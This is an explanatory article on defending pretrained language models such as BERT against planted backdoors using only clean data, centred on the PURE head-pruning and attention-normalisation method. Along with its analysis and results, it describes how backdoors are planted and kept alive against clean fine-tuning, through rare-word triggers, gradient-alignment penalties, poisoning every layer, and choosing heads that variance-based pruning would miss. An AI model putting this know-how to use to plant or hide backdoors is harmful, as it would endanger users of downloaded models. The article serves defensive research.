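# Limits of backdoor defenses that rely on a clean dataset: pruning and attention normalisation by downstream users

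## What a downstream user with only clean data can and cannot see

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be a rare word, a sentence structure or a writing style in text, or a small patch of pixels in an image. On all other inputs the model performs about as well as one without a backdoor, which makes the backdoor hard to find. Attackers usually plant one by adding the trigger to some of the training examples, changing the labels of those examples to the answer they want, and training the model on the altered and unaltered examples together. The poisoning rate is the share of the attacker's training examples that contain the trigger.

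Backdoors matter most to people who use models that others trained. Most users can't afford to train a large model, so they download one, or pay a third party to train it, and then adapt the result. Any backdoor is already in the model's parameters by then. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 defenses from 2018 to 2025 and found that nearly 60% work on a model after training. Several of these need only a clean set, which is a collection of trigger-free examples.

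### A review classifier with a planted word

Suppose a user wants to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The user downloads a language model and fine-tunes it on private reviews, which means training it further on new data, usually briefly and in small steps, so that it adapts to the task but keeps most of its abilities. The supplier had already trained the model to label any review containing the string "cf" as positive, but none of the private reviews contains "cf".

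In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted a backdoor in the language model BERT that any of five rare strings, including "cf", would trigger. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary user would on SST-2, a public set of labelled sentences from film reviews. The model gave a test sentence calling a film lifeless a 0.10% probability of being positive, and 100% when "cf" was added. With one version of the attack, the model classified every negative sentence containing a trigger as positive, while its accuracy on ordinary sentences was 93.1%, compared with 92.9% for an unpoisoned BERT.

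The supplier did not need the user's reviews for this. Researchers call it "full data knowledge" when the attacker poisons the model on the same dataset the user will fine-tune on, and "domain shift" when the attacker has only a stand-in. Kurita and colleagues used IMDb, Yelp and Amazon reviews as stand-ins, and the same version of the attack still flipped the model's classification of at least 99.8% of the triggered sentences.

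Poisoning rates vary widely between experiments. A supplier who controls the whole training run can use a high rate, and poisoning half the training examples is common for rare-word triggers. Rates of 1% and 5% are usual in the literature that Abad and colleagues reviewed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough to plant a backdoor that survived all later clean training.

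### Attention heads and the token that carries the answer

BERT cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector of numbers, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the standard version. Each layer has twelve attention heads working in parallel, and each head sets how much every token draws on every other token. A head computes a table of weights

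A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d),

where the rows of Q and K are vectors that the head derives from the tokens ("queries" and "keys") and d is the length of a key vector. The entry in row i and column j is the weight that token i gives to token j. The softmax function makes each row add up to one, so a head that gives more weight to one token has less for the others.

BERT-type classifiers put an extra token called CLS, which stands for no word, at the front of every text. After the last layer, a small linear classifier predicts the label from the CLS vector alone. The trigger "cf" can therefore change the prediction only through the information CLS takes from it, directly or by way of other tokens. *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models via Head Pruning and Attention Normalization* (Zhao, Xu and Yuan, 2024) targets this route with a method called PURE, which switches off selected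 attention heads and adds a training penalty against CLS attention that concentrates on one token.

Pruning means switching off parts of a network. Engineers first used it to reduce the computation needed to run networks, after noticing that many units could be removed with little loss of accuracy. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) used it against backdoors by removing the neurons that stay inactive on clean data and then fine-tuning the remaining network.

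### What the user holds and what the user lacks

The user has the model's weights and a set of clean, labelled examples. They can run the model, record the activity of every head and neuron, compute gradients, edit any parameter and measure accuracy. They do not know the trigger or the label it forces, and they have neither poisoned examples nor a trusted copy of the model. Zhao and colleagues make exactly these assumptions. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) similarly assumes that people who download tool-using language models receive a checkpoint and no information about how it was made.

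A user with only clean data lacks the trigger and a trusted reference model, either of which would allow a defense that works fairly well. A user who has the trigger can run the model on the same prompts with and without it, take the average difference in internal activations, and edit the weights so that they no longer write in that direction. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) tested this method, which had the lowest mean attack success of the defenses compared. A user who has a trusted reference model can sometimes identify the trigger from the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) scores each token by how the suspect model differs from the reference, and often ranked one of the trigger's tokens first out of 49,152. However, an attacker who knew the statistic could suppress it during training without weakening the backdoor.

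The user could also plant a second backdoor with their own trigger to try to overwrite the first. Huang and colleagues found that this erased about 56% of the original backdoors over 115 experiments, and that training the planted backdoor away afterwards removed almost all the rest. But the user would have to build triggered data for this, so a clean dataset is not enough.

A user with only clean data can still search for trigger words. Kurita and colleagues suggested inserting every vocabulary word, one at a time, into sample texts and recording how often the label flips. Rare words that flip nearly every label are suspect. The planted strings stood out on the sentiment and toxicity tasks, but less clearly on spam detection, where the attack had worked less well.

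A vocabulary scan depends on the trigger being a single word. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, trained a model to react to the pair "cf bb" and to treat either half alone as ordinary text. BERT's vocabulary has roughly 30,000 entries, so a scan for such pairs would have to cover about 900 million ordered combinations. If the trigger is a sentence structure or a writing style, there is no list to scan.

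The user can still run the ordinary accuracy check, but it is nearly useless for detecting a backdoor. The poisoned models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* matched the unpoisoned one on every benchmark and produced the malicious output on at most 0.06% of trigger-free prompts.

### Why fine-tuning on clean reviews can spare the backdoor

The user's own fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor. Each step measures the loss (how far the model's answers are from the correct labels) on a batch of clean reviews, then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. The size of the move depends on the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss on these reviews has a gradient of zero, so the step leaves it unchanged.

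The embedding of the trigger word "cf" is the clearest example of what clean data cannot reveal. None of the user's private reviews contain the string, so its vector is never used and its gradient is zero. Attackers choose rare words partly for this reason. A common word like "the" would trigger the backdoor on unrelated texts, and training on the user's data would soon overwrite it.

Something similar can happen deeper in the network. In the image, speech and traffic-sign models that Liu and colleagues studied, a neuron outputs zero whenever its summed input is negative. If a neuron fires on the trigger but outputs zero on every clean input, a small change to its incoming weights leaves its output on clean data at zero, and its outgoing weights multiply only zeros. Clean fine-tuning therefore changes neither set of weights.

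Other parameters serve clean and triggered inputs alike, and those do move. Kurita and colleagues worked out what one fine-tuning step does to the backdoor. Write L_FT for the user's loss on clean data, L_P for the attacker's loss (low when triggered texts get the attacker's label), θ for the parameters and η for the learning rate, which scales the size of each step. Then, to first order,

L_P(θ − η∇L_FT) − L_P(θ) ≈ −η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT.

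If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, L_P rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are unrelated, the product is near zero and the backdoor stays about as strong. If they agree, the user's training strengthens the backdoor. A clean dataset doesn't guarantee the first outcome, and the attacker can work against it in advance. The version of the attack that left accuracy at 93.1% does this by adding a penalty during poisoning whenever the product is negative.

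The attacker can also choose where in the network to put the backdoor. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes BERT's top layers considerably but barely changes the first layers, so they poisoned every layer. After fine-tuning on SST-2 at a high learning rate, their triggers still flipped the model's predictions on 56.5% of texts, compared with 12.0% for a plain poisoning attack.

This explains how a backdoor can survive clean fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that one must. In the 2018 results, fine-tuning alone cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0% on face recognition, from 77% to 43.5% on speech and from 99.1% to 92.1% on traffic signs. Clean accuracy held steady or rose slightly in all three, so the user could not have told from it which model no longer responded to the attack.

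Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor also depends heavily on the learning rate. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) fine-tuned fourteen backdoored image classifiers on clean data and counted a backdoor as removed when the trigger worked at most 5% of the time. They removed none at a learning rate of 0.01, one at 0.02, and all fourteen at 0.05. Kurita and colleagues had seen the same tendency in text, where raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 cut the flips from 100% to 65% and lowered accuracy by about two points. A researcher who knows the trigger can test which learning rate works, but the user has to guess, and normal accuracy doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a poisoned language model fine-tuned on news classification reached 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% from a clean starting point, and the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time.

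### Attack success, clean accuracy and the floor

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Experiments on text classifiers often use a form of ASR called the label flip rate (LFR), which leaves out texts that already belong to the attacker's target class. For the review classifier it is

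LFR = triggered negative reviews labelled positive ÷ all triggered negative reviews.

Studies define attack success slightly differently. In the traffic-sign attack, any wrong answer counts as a success, which is easier to achieve than one particular wrong answer, so its success rates are higher than they would be under other studies' definitions.

A defense can rarely reduce the LFR to zero, because even a classifier that was never poisoned mislabels some negative reviews. The practical floor is the rate at which a never-poisoned model gives the attacker's answer on the same triggered inputs, and this rate varies more than one might expect.

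| Fine-tuning and test data | Trigger | LFR of a never-poisoned BERT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | rare word | 4.2% | Kurita and colleagues |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | rare word | 8.9% | Li and colleagues |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | rare word | 8.3% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | writing style | 17.8% | Zhao and colleagues |
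| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | sentence structure | 25.5% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Emails (Enron spam set) | rare words | 0.4% | Kurita and colleagues |

For rare words, the floor is roughly the classifier's ordinary error rate. Style and structure triggers require software to rewrite the whole sentence, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that this loses some of the meaning, so even a model without a backdoor makes more errors. An LFR of 30% after a defense is therefore poor against the rare word "cf" but close to the best possible against a sentence-structure trigger. In the layerwise experiment, the plain attack's LFR was 12.0% against a floor of 8.9%, so fine-tuning had almost entirely removed that backdoor.

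A low ASR can also mean that the model no longer classifies well. Xu and colleagues found that an early implementation of one pruning defense had left some ten-class image classifiers at 10% clean accuracy, which is chance, and that they had counted these as successful removals under their own criterion. They now also require clean accuracy to stay within 20 percentage points of its original value. Published papers often omit the clean accuracy needed for this check. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of defense papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences report ASR, but only 48% and 39% report clean accuracy.

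The user can't measure ASR or the floor, yet some published results depend on a measurement that no user could make. One pruning defense in a standard benchmark sets its cut-off using attack success on the test set. When Xu and colleagues replaced that with a rule that never uses attack success, the accuracy lost by applying the defense to a never-poisoned model rose from about 2.5 points to 6.4.

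Any defense of this kind raises the questions of how much of the backdoor it removed, measured against the floor and alongside clean accuracy, and how much the result depended on the clean set. The user relies on that set to find the idle heads or neurons, retrain the model and decide when to stop pruning. The set may be too small for some of these tasks, contain triggered examples nobody noticed, or differ in kind from the text the model will process in use. Experiments tend to give the defender a generous clean set. Zhao and colleagues provided 60,570 labelled sentences for training and 6,730 for validation, far more than a user with a few hundred private reviews has.

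## How PURE prunes attention heads and normalises attention

PURE (Zhao et al., ICML 2024) builds on an attention pattern that other researchers had found in backdoored BERT models. The pattern appears only when the input contains the trigger, so PURE has to estimate from clean text which heads would show it.

### Attention focus drifting

For *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022), Lyu, Zheng and colleagues trained 1,375 sentiment classifiers, about half of them with a backdoor, and compared how their heads behaved on texts with and without the trigger. In the backdoored models, some heads worked normally until the trigger appeared. Most tokens then put their largest attention weight on the trigger, whatever the sentence meant. In one review, a head that had focused on "brilliant" switched to the trigger word, "entirely", when the researchers inserted it. They called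 this attention focus drifting.

Their definition uses a head's whole table of weights. A head counts as focused if, in enough sentences, the same token gets the largest weight in more than a set share of the rows. It has drifted if that token becomes the trigger once the trigger is in the text. Among classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews, 86% of the backdoored ones had at least one drifting head of the kind that normally focuses on punctuation or BERT's special tokens, compared with only 1% of the clean ones. Most of the drifting heads were in the last three of the twelve layers.

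Attention shifts towards the trigger far more in some heads than in others. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) found that tokens in a backdoored BERT gave a trigger 12.5% of their attention on average over all heads, compared with 4.2% in a clean model. In the top 1% of heads, the average was 89%, compared with 21%. To test whether concentrated attention helps to create a backdoor, Lyu added a term to the attacker's loss that pushed randomly chosen heads in every layer to attend to the trigger. With 1% of the training examples poisoned and their labels left correct, this raised the success rate of a rare-word attack from 21.8% to 100%.

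Drifting heads don't account for the whole backdoor, though. Lyu and colleagues used their knowledge of the trigger to find the drifting heads and switched them all off. Accuracy on triggered texts rose by 22 to 32 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The attacks had succeeded on 97% to 100% of those texts, so the pruned models still got most of them wrong. The researchers did no fine-tuning afterwards, which might have helped, but they also knew the trigger, which ordinary users don't.

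### A sign that shows on clean text

Zhao and colleagues ran a pilot experiment to look for a sign of drifting that a user could measure. They inserted "cf", "bb", "ak" and "mn" into half of the negative reviews in the IMDB training set, relabelled those reviews as positive, and trained BERT on the modified set. Then they fine-tuned the model on clean IMDB reviews, as a user would. They examined only the attention weights from the CLS token to the other tokens, because the classifier uses CLS to make its prediction. When they added "bb" to the text "bad film to be honest", "bb" received over 90% of the CLS attention in heads 6, 8, 9, 11 and 12 of the last layer.

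To compare heads they used the variance of the CLS weights. Write a_j for the weight that CLS gives to token j in a text of n tokens. The weights add up to one, so their mean is 1/n, and

Var = Σ_j (a_j − 1/n)² / (n − 1).

In a text of four tokens, the mean attention weight is 0.25. If CLS gives each token 0.25, the variance is zero. If the weights are (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the squared differences from the mean are 0.2025 for the first token and 0.0225 for each of the others, which add up to 0.27. Dividing by three gives a variance of 0.09. If one token gets all the attention, the variance is 0.25, the maximum for four tokens. In general the maximum is 1/n for n tokens, so the scale depends on the length of the text. The pilot used texts of up to 256 tokens, and at that length the maximum is about 0.0039.

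A head's variance score is its attention variance averaged over many texts (2,000 in the pilot). Head 6 of layer 12 scored above 0.0035 on negative reviews containing a trigger and below 0.0005 on the same reviews without one. For a single text of 256 tokens, a variance of 0.0035 means that one token receives at least about 90% of the attention, while at 0.0005 no token can receive more than about 36%. Heads 8, 9, 11 and 12 showed the same contrast.

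PURE prunes attention heads that have low variance on clean text. The heads that a trigger takes over often have low variance on such text, so this pruning should remove many of them even if the user doesn't know the trigger. The idea came from the dormant neurons that Liu and colleagues described in 2018. The analogy is loose, because a dormant neuron outputs nothing on clean inputs, whereas a low-variance head still passes on a blend of many tokens. The evidence is also narrow, since the pilot covered one BERT model, one dataset and four rare words.

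### The pruning procedure

The method has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the downloaded model on the clean training set. This gives a working classifier that probably still has the backdoor.
2. Run the clean validation texts through the classifier and compute a variance score for each of its 144 heads.
3. Switch off the head with the lowest score and measure validation accuracy. Continue with the next lowest until accuracy falls below 85%.
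4. Return to the original download and switch off the same heads there.
5. Fine-tune the pruned download on the clean training set, with a penalty on concentrated CLS attention added to the loss.

Zhao and colleagues switch off a head by setting both its attention weights and its part of the layer's skip connection to zero, as Lyu and colleagues had done. The skip connection carries the layer's input past the attention step and adds it to the output, so information could otherwise get around a head whose weights are all zero.

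The algorithm computes the scores once, before any pruning. Removing a head in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so the scores for heads in those layers may be out of date when the user prunes them. The algorithm also does not restore the last head it prunes, which takes accuracy below the limit. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) keeps the 85% limit for its own gradient-based rule but restores heads when accuracy falls below it.

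The 85% accuracy limit determines how many heads PURE prunes. A lower limit removes more heads and tends to weaken the backdoor further, but it also reduces clean accuracy. On SST-2, a fine-tuned BERT starts at about 92%, so it loses about seven points during pruning. The second fine-tuning recovers most of that loss, and the finished models usually reach about 91%. Because the limit is an absolute number, pruning would stop after a single head on a harder task where the classifier only reaches 80%. The user would then have to pick another limit without any way of measuring the backdoor.

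A small validation set could also make pruning stop many heads too early or too late by chance. The sampling error on an accuracy near 85% is about 0.4 points with the 6,730 sentences that Zhao and colleagues held out, but about 3.6 points with 100 held-out reviews, which is half the distance between the starting accuracy and the limit.

The procedure takes fairly little compute. It fine-tunes the model twice, so it took a little over 2,000 seconds per model in the paper's tests, compared with about 1,040 for ordinary fine-tuning.

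### Hijacked heads that pruning leaves in place

Low variance on clean text is only a proxy for being open to hijacking, and it can fail in both directions.

Some low-variance heads are useful. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found that CLS attention in the last layer of an ordinary BERT with no backdoor was already very broad. Its entropy, another measure of spread, was 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. They thought this made sense because BERT's original training uses the CLS vector to summarise a whole passage. A never-poisoned model therefore also has low-variance heads, and PURE will prune some of them. In a backdoored model, pruning useful heads early uses up some of the accuracy loss the user will accept, so pruning may stop before it reaches the hijacked heads.

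PURE can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping a hijacked head that has high variance on clean text. By Lyu and colleagues' definition, a drifting head already focuses on one token before any trigger appears. On the IMDB models, switching off the drifting heads that normally focus on separators (punctuation and the special markers) recovered 22 points of accuracy on triggered reviews, while switching off those that normally focus on sentiment words recovered only two. Clark and colleagues found that heads in BERT's middle layers put over half their attention on SEP, the marker that ends a text, and suspected that a head does this when it has nothing to contribute. Such a head may be idle and easy to take over, but its attention is still concentrated. If its CLS row is too, PURE will prune it late or never. It isn't clear how many such heads PURE would miss, because Clark and colleagues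 report the spread of CLS attention only as an average for each layer, and Lyu and colleagues count the rows of all tokens together.

Zhao and colleagues recognise the problem and give head 11 of the last layer as an example. Without a trigger, it gives most of its CLS attention to "bad", which is sensible for a sentiment classifier. With the trigger, it switches to "bb". They write that pruning can't remove heads like this one. Earlier, however, they listed head 11 among the heads with low scores on clean text. The most likely explanation is that the earlier statement is about an average over 2,000 reviews and the later one is about a single sentence. If so, head 11 is a poor example of a head that the score would miss, though the general point holds.

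*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from much larger text-generating models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining, so that three Latin words make the models switch from English to French or German. To find the heads responsible, the researchers ran a model on a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much likelier the foreign continuation became. They used a similar test to find the heads that set the output language in ordinary text. Between three and six of the top ten heads were the same in both lists, where chance would give almost none. The researchers warn that simply removing such heads could damage the model's general abilities.

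This backdoor uses a skill the models already had, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing heads in the same way. A label-flipping trigger in a small classifier may behave differently. Still, an attacker who controls training can choose which heads carry the backdoor. The attack in Lyu's dissertation picks heads at random, regardless of how they behave on clean text, so there is little reason to expect them to be the low-variance ones. Zhao and colleagues did not include this attack among the five they tested.

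### The penalty on concentrated attention

The normalisation step is PURE's answer to the heads that survive. Zhao and colleagues give two reasons for needing it: pruning has to stop once accuracy falls too far, and some trigger-sensitive heads have high variance on clean text. During the second fine-tuning they therefore minimise

L = L_C + μ Σ_l λ_l Σ_h ‖A_h^l[CLS]‖₂.

L_C is the classification loss on clean text. A_h^l[CLS] is the list of attention weights from CLS to the tokens, in head h of layer l. The double bars stand for its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. μ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and λ_l sets its strength in layer l.

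The norm is smallest when attention is spread evenly, where it equals 1/√n for n tokens. For the four-token text, equal weights give √(4 × 0.0625) = 0.5, the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) give √0.52, or about 0.72, and a single token with all the attention gives 1. A head that puts most of its CLS attention on one word therefore raises the loss, so training spreads its attention over more of the sentence unless the concentration improves classification enough to offset the increase.

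In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues describe this as normalising "the weights of remaining attention heads". These weights are the attention scores that the model computes afresh for every text, not its stored parameters, which are also called weights. PURE's penalty therefore differs from weight decay, a common training technique that penalises the size of the parameters. PURE's penalty changes the parameters only indirectly, through the gradient.

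The layer coefficients come from the variance scores:

λ_l = −log₂(average variance score of the remaining heads in layer l).

PURE then rescales the coefficients so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. For example, if three layers have average scores of 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.002, the formula gives roughly 11, 10 and 9, which rescale to 1, 0.5 and 0. The penalty is strongest where attention is already broad and weakest where heads focus on particular words, which protects the heads that pick out words like "bad". However, the layer with the most concentrated attention gets no penalty at all, so only ordinary fine-tuning acts on a hijacked head there. When Zhao and colleagues set every coefficient to 1 instead, clean accuracy was clearly worse and the backdoor was no weaker.

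The order of the steps also matters because pruning affects the coefficients. If the user skips pruning, the low-variance heads remain, which lowers the average score of their layers and raises those layers' coefficients. Normalisation then pushes heads that should focus on meaningful words to spread their attention more evenly, and clean accuracy fell in some of the tests.

PURE removes the heads that spread their attention on clean text and then trains the remaining heads to spread theirs. This looks slightly contradictory, since the norm and the variance measure the same thing, with ‖A‖² = 1/n + (n − 1)Var. The steps make sense together only because they use the measurement for different purposes. When pruning, the user takes a low score as a sign that the trigger may have taken over the head. When fine-tuning, the user wants to limit how strongly any head can favour one token, including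 a token that isn't in the clean data.

Only experiments can show whether that limit also applies to the trigger. Training applies the penalty only to clean texts, so the loss doesn't measure attention to "bb", and the embedding of "bb" gets no gradient. But the penalty does change the matrices that convert every token's vector into queries and keys, and attention scores depend on these matrices. If training flattens the scores of ordinary words by shrinking the matrices, the trigger's score should probably shrink too. In most of the rare-word tests, the attack did become much weaker.

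The user also has to choose μ. Zhao and colleagues used 0.15 against rare-word triggers and 0.05 against sentence-structure and writing-style triggers, which they say they chose by clean validation accuracy. A user can do the same, but doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect and would have to use one value for all types. Raising μ much further worsened both clean accuracy and the label flip rate, because heads with nearly even attention classify badly.

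PURE's design assumes a trigger that occupies one token. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) object that a sentence-level trigger disperses attention, leaving no single token for it to drift to. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a head gives 90% of its CLS attention to the trigger in a text of 256 tokens. If the trigger is one word, the variance is about 0.0032 and the norm 0.90. If it is a clause of ten words that share the attention equally, the variance is about 0.0003 and the norm 0.28. The clause has as much influence on the CLS vector, but the head's score on PURE's measure is close to head 6's on clean reviews.

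## How much of a backdoor PURE removes

PURE penalises attention that concentrates on one token, so it should work better against rare-word triggers than against triggers based on sentence structure or writing style. The results of Zhao and colleagues' 2024 tests mostly fit this expectation. In eight of the nine rare-word tests on BERT, PURE removed over 90% of the backdoor that had survived ordinary fine-tuning. Against the structure and style triggers, it removed less than half. In the ninth rare-word test, the attacker poisoned every layer of BERT using the user's own dataset, and PURE left about two thirds of the backdoor in place.

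### Five attacks on three models

Zhao and colleagues planted backdoors in BERT, RoBERTa (which has the same design but longer pretraining) and DistilBERT (a smaller model trained to imitate BERT). They then acted as the user, fine-tuning each model on clean SST-2 texts, and tested it on 872 sentences with and without triggers. The attacker always wanted negative texts labelled positive. They reported the average and standard deviation over five runs with different random seeds.

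Three of the five attacks insert "cf", "bb", "ak" or "mn" into a text, and they differ only in how the attacker trains the model. BadNets, named after a 2017 paper on image classifiers, uses ordinary training on a mixture of poisoned and clean texts. RIPPLe, by Kurita and colleagues, penalises conflict between the attacker's gradient and the user's. Layerwise weight poisoning (LWP), by Li and colleagues, trains the backdoor into every layer, including the early ones that fine-tuning barely changes.

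The other two attacks use software to rewrite the whole text. HiddenKiller gives it a fixed sentence structure, with a subordinate clause before the main clause. StyleBkd rewrites it in the style of the Bible.

For the rare-word attacks, Zhao and colleagues tested both full data knowledge (poisoning on SST-2 itself) and domain shift (poisoning on IMDB or Yelp reviews). They tested HiddenKiller and StyleBkd only on BERT and only with full data knowledge. They left out domain shift for these two attacks because the rewriting software was slow on long texts or could not handle more than 50 word pieces, and most IMDB and Yelp reviews are longer than that.

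The PURE paper compares PURE with plain fine-tuning and two other defenses that need only clean data. One is fine-tuning at a higher learning rate, 0.00005 instead of 0.00002. The other is maximum-entropy fine-tuning, which first trains the model to give all labels probabilities as equal as possible on every text, and then fine-tunes it normally. The first step is meant to disrupt the link between trigger and label.

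### Results on BERT

The floor for a never-poisoned BERT is 8.27% for rare words, 25.47% for the trigger structure and 17.80% for the trigger style, so a raw fall in the label flip rate (LFR) is hard to compare across triggers. A fairer measure is the share of the backdoor that PURE removed, counting only the part above the floor:

share removed = (LFR after plain fine-tuning − LFR after PURE) ÷ (LFR after plain fine-tuning − floor).

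For BadNets planted with IMDB reviews this is (83.18 − 9.53) ÷ (83.18 − 8.27), or 73.65 ÷ 74.91, which is about 98%.

| Attack on BERT | Attacker's data | LFR, plain fine-tuning | LFR, PURE | Clean accuracy, plain fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, PURE | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | IMDB | 83.2% | 9.5% | 92.8% | 91.5% | 98% |
| LWP | IMDB | 98.3% | 14.6% | 92.3% | 90.7% | 93% |
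| LWP | SST-2 (the user's) | 100% | 71.1% | 90.0% | 88.9% | 32% |
| HiddenKiller (structure) | SST-2 (the user's) | 41.7% | 34.5% | 91.9% | 91.6% | 44% |
| StyleBkd (style) | SST-2 (the user's) | 35.4% | 29.5% | 92.3% | 91.7% | 33% |

The BadNets result is about as good as this test could show. It is 1.3 points above the floor, which is five or six of the negative sentences that make up roughly half of the 872 in the test set.

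PURE did almost as well in the other BadNets and RIPPLe tests. Across the three models and three sources of poisoned data, the LFR was between 56% and 100% after plain fine-tuning and between 8% and 19% after PURE. Any loss of clean accuracy was small, at most 2.8 points relative to plain fine-tuning in the 27 rare-word tests, including those with LWP.

A removal looks more impressive when the backdoor was strong to begin with, and that strength can differ between experiments that use the same attack. When Kurita and colleagues planted BadNets with IMDB reviews and fine-tuned on SST-2, only 14.5% of the triggered sentences flipped, and clean accuracy was down to 83.1%. A perfect defense could have lowered the flip rate by only about ten points. Zhao and colleagues started from an LFR of 83.2%, with a standard deviation of 16 points between seeds.

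PURE failed to lower the LFR in only one rare-word test, on RoBERTa with LWP planted from IMDB reviews. The LFR was 18.1% after plain fine-tuning, 18.7% after PURE and 14.1% after fine-tuning with the higher learning rate. Zhao and colleagues ran the never-poisoned control only on BERT, so RoBERTa's LFR without a backdoor is unknown. But PURE reached about 8% on RoBERTa against BadNets, which suggests that the LFR without a backdoor is well below 18% and that part of the LWP backdoor remained.

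### Attackers who have the user's data

A backdoor is much harder to remove when the attacker poisons the model on the user's own dataset. On BERT, plain fine-tuning left the BadNets LFR at 83% when the attacker had used IMDB, 99% with Yelp and 100% with SST-2. The higher learning rate widened the gap, leaving LFRs of 38%, 74% and 99% respectively.

The gradient argument may explain this. The attacker in the full-knowledge tests trained for five passes over SST-2, clean texts included, so the model already fitted the user's data. The user's loss therefore starts low and its gradients are small, so fine-tuning changes the parameters very little. A model trained on long IMDB reviews has to change more to fit the short texts of SST-2, which may remove some of the backdoor.

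PURE worked against BadNets and RIPPLe but not against LWP. On BERT, the label flip rate (LFR) for LWP after PURE was 14.6% with IMDB, 16.9% with Yelp and 71.1% with SST-2. With SST-2, it was also 57.8% on RoBERTa and 76.2% on DistilBERT. The other three defenses did worse with SST-2, leaving the LFR at 100% on BERT and DistilBERT and above 80% on RoBERTa.

The results that apply to a user depend on where the user's data came from. Kurita and colleagues point out that an attacker has full data knowledge when the user fine-tunes on a public dataset, and nearly full knowledge when the attacker can scrape similar data from public sources. The supplier of the review classifier could not have seen the user's private reviews, so the domain-shift results are more relevant. If the user had collected the reviews from a public website, the attacker might have collected them too.

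### Structure and style triggers

The structure and style backdoors were already weak before PURE was applied. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained BERT directly on poisoned SST-2 and did not fine-tune it afterwards. The model gave the attacker's label to 98.2% of the texts with the trigger structure and 94.7% of those in biblical style. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, these rates were 41.7% and 35.4% after the user's plain fine-tuning, only 16 to 18 points above the floor. If their attacks started out as strong as those of Shen and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning had removed most of both backdoors. That would make sense, since clean reviews contain many subordinate clauses, and training on them changes how the model treats such clauses. The same training does not change the embedding of "cf".

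PURE lowered the LFR by another 7.2 points for the structure trigger and 5.8 for the style trigger. Fine-tuning at the higher learning rate did slightly better, with LFRs of 33.4% and 28.2%, and took about half as long. A user facing only these two triggers would gain little from PURE. In a 2025 re-test, Jin and colleagues got almost the same LFR after PURE for the structure trigger, 35.3%.

### How the choice of floor changes the result

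The shares removed in the table are calculated with the floor from plain fine-tuning of a never-poisoned BERT. When Zhao and colleagues applied PURE to that clean model, its clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.9%, and its LFR rose from 8.27% to 10.28% for rare words, from 25.47% to 30.28% for structure and from 17.80% to 23.22% for style. Some of the flips that remain after PURE are therefore errors that PURE itself introduced.

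One way to allow for this is to use the PURE figures as the floor throughout. Another is to compare each model with its own control. The gap between the two plainly fine-tuned models then measures the backdoor before the defense, and the gap between the two models treated with PURE measures it afterwards. For structure, the gap falls from 41.73 − 25.47 = 16.26 points to 34.53 − 30.28 = 4.25 points, a reduction of 74%.

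| Attack on BERT | Floor from plain fine-tuning | Floor from PURE | Each model against its own control |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, IMDB | 98% | 101% | 101% |
| LWP, SST-2 | 32% | 32% | 34% |
| HiddenKiller (structure) | 44% | 63% | 74% |
| StyleBkd (style) | 33% | 48% | 64% |

The choice hardly matters for rare words, where the backdoor is many times larger than the floor. For structure and style, it changes the share removed from less than half to most. These two estimates are also much less certain. The structure floor varied by 2.2 points between seeds, and raising or lowering it by that much changes the 44% to 51% or 39%. A share above 100% means that the backdoored model had a slightly lower LFR than the clean model after PURE, which is probably noise.

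Comparing each model with its own control is the better way to study what PURE does to the backdoor. It is close to Shen and colleagues' recommendation to subtract a clean model's attack success rate from the poisoned model's, so that errors the trigger didn't cause are not credited to the attack. But the user cares about how many negative reviews an attacker can pass off as positive, whatever the cause, so the plain floor is the right baseline for them. The choice affects how PURE compares with the higher learning rate. Against its own control, the higher learning rate removed about half of each backdoor, so PURE looks clearly better, but PURE's model let slightly more of the attacker's texts through than the higher learning rate did.

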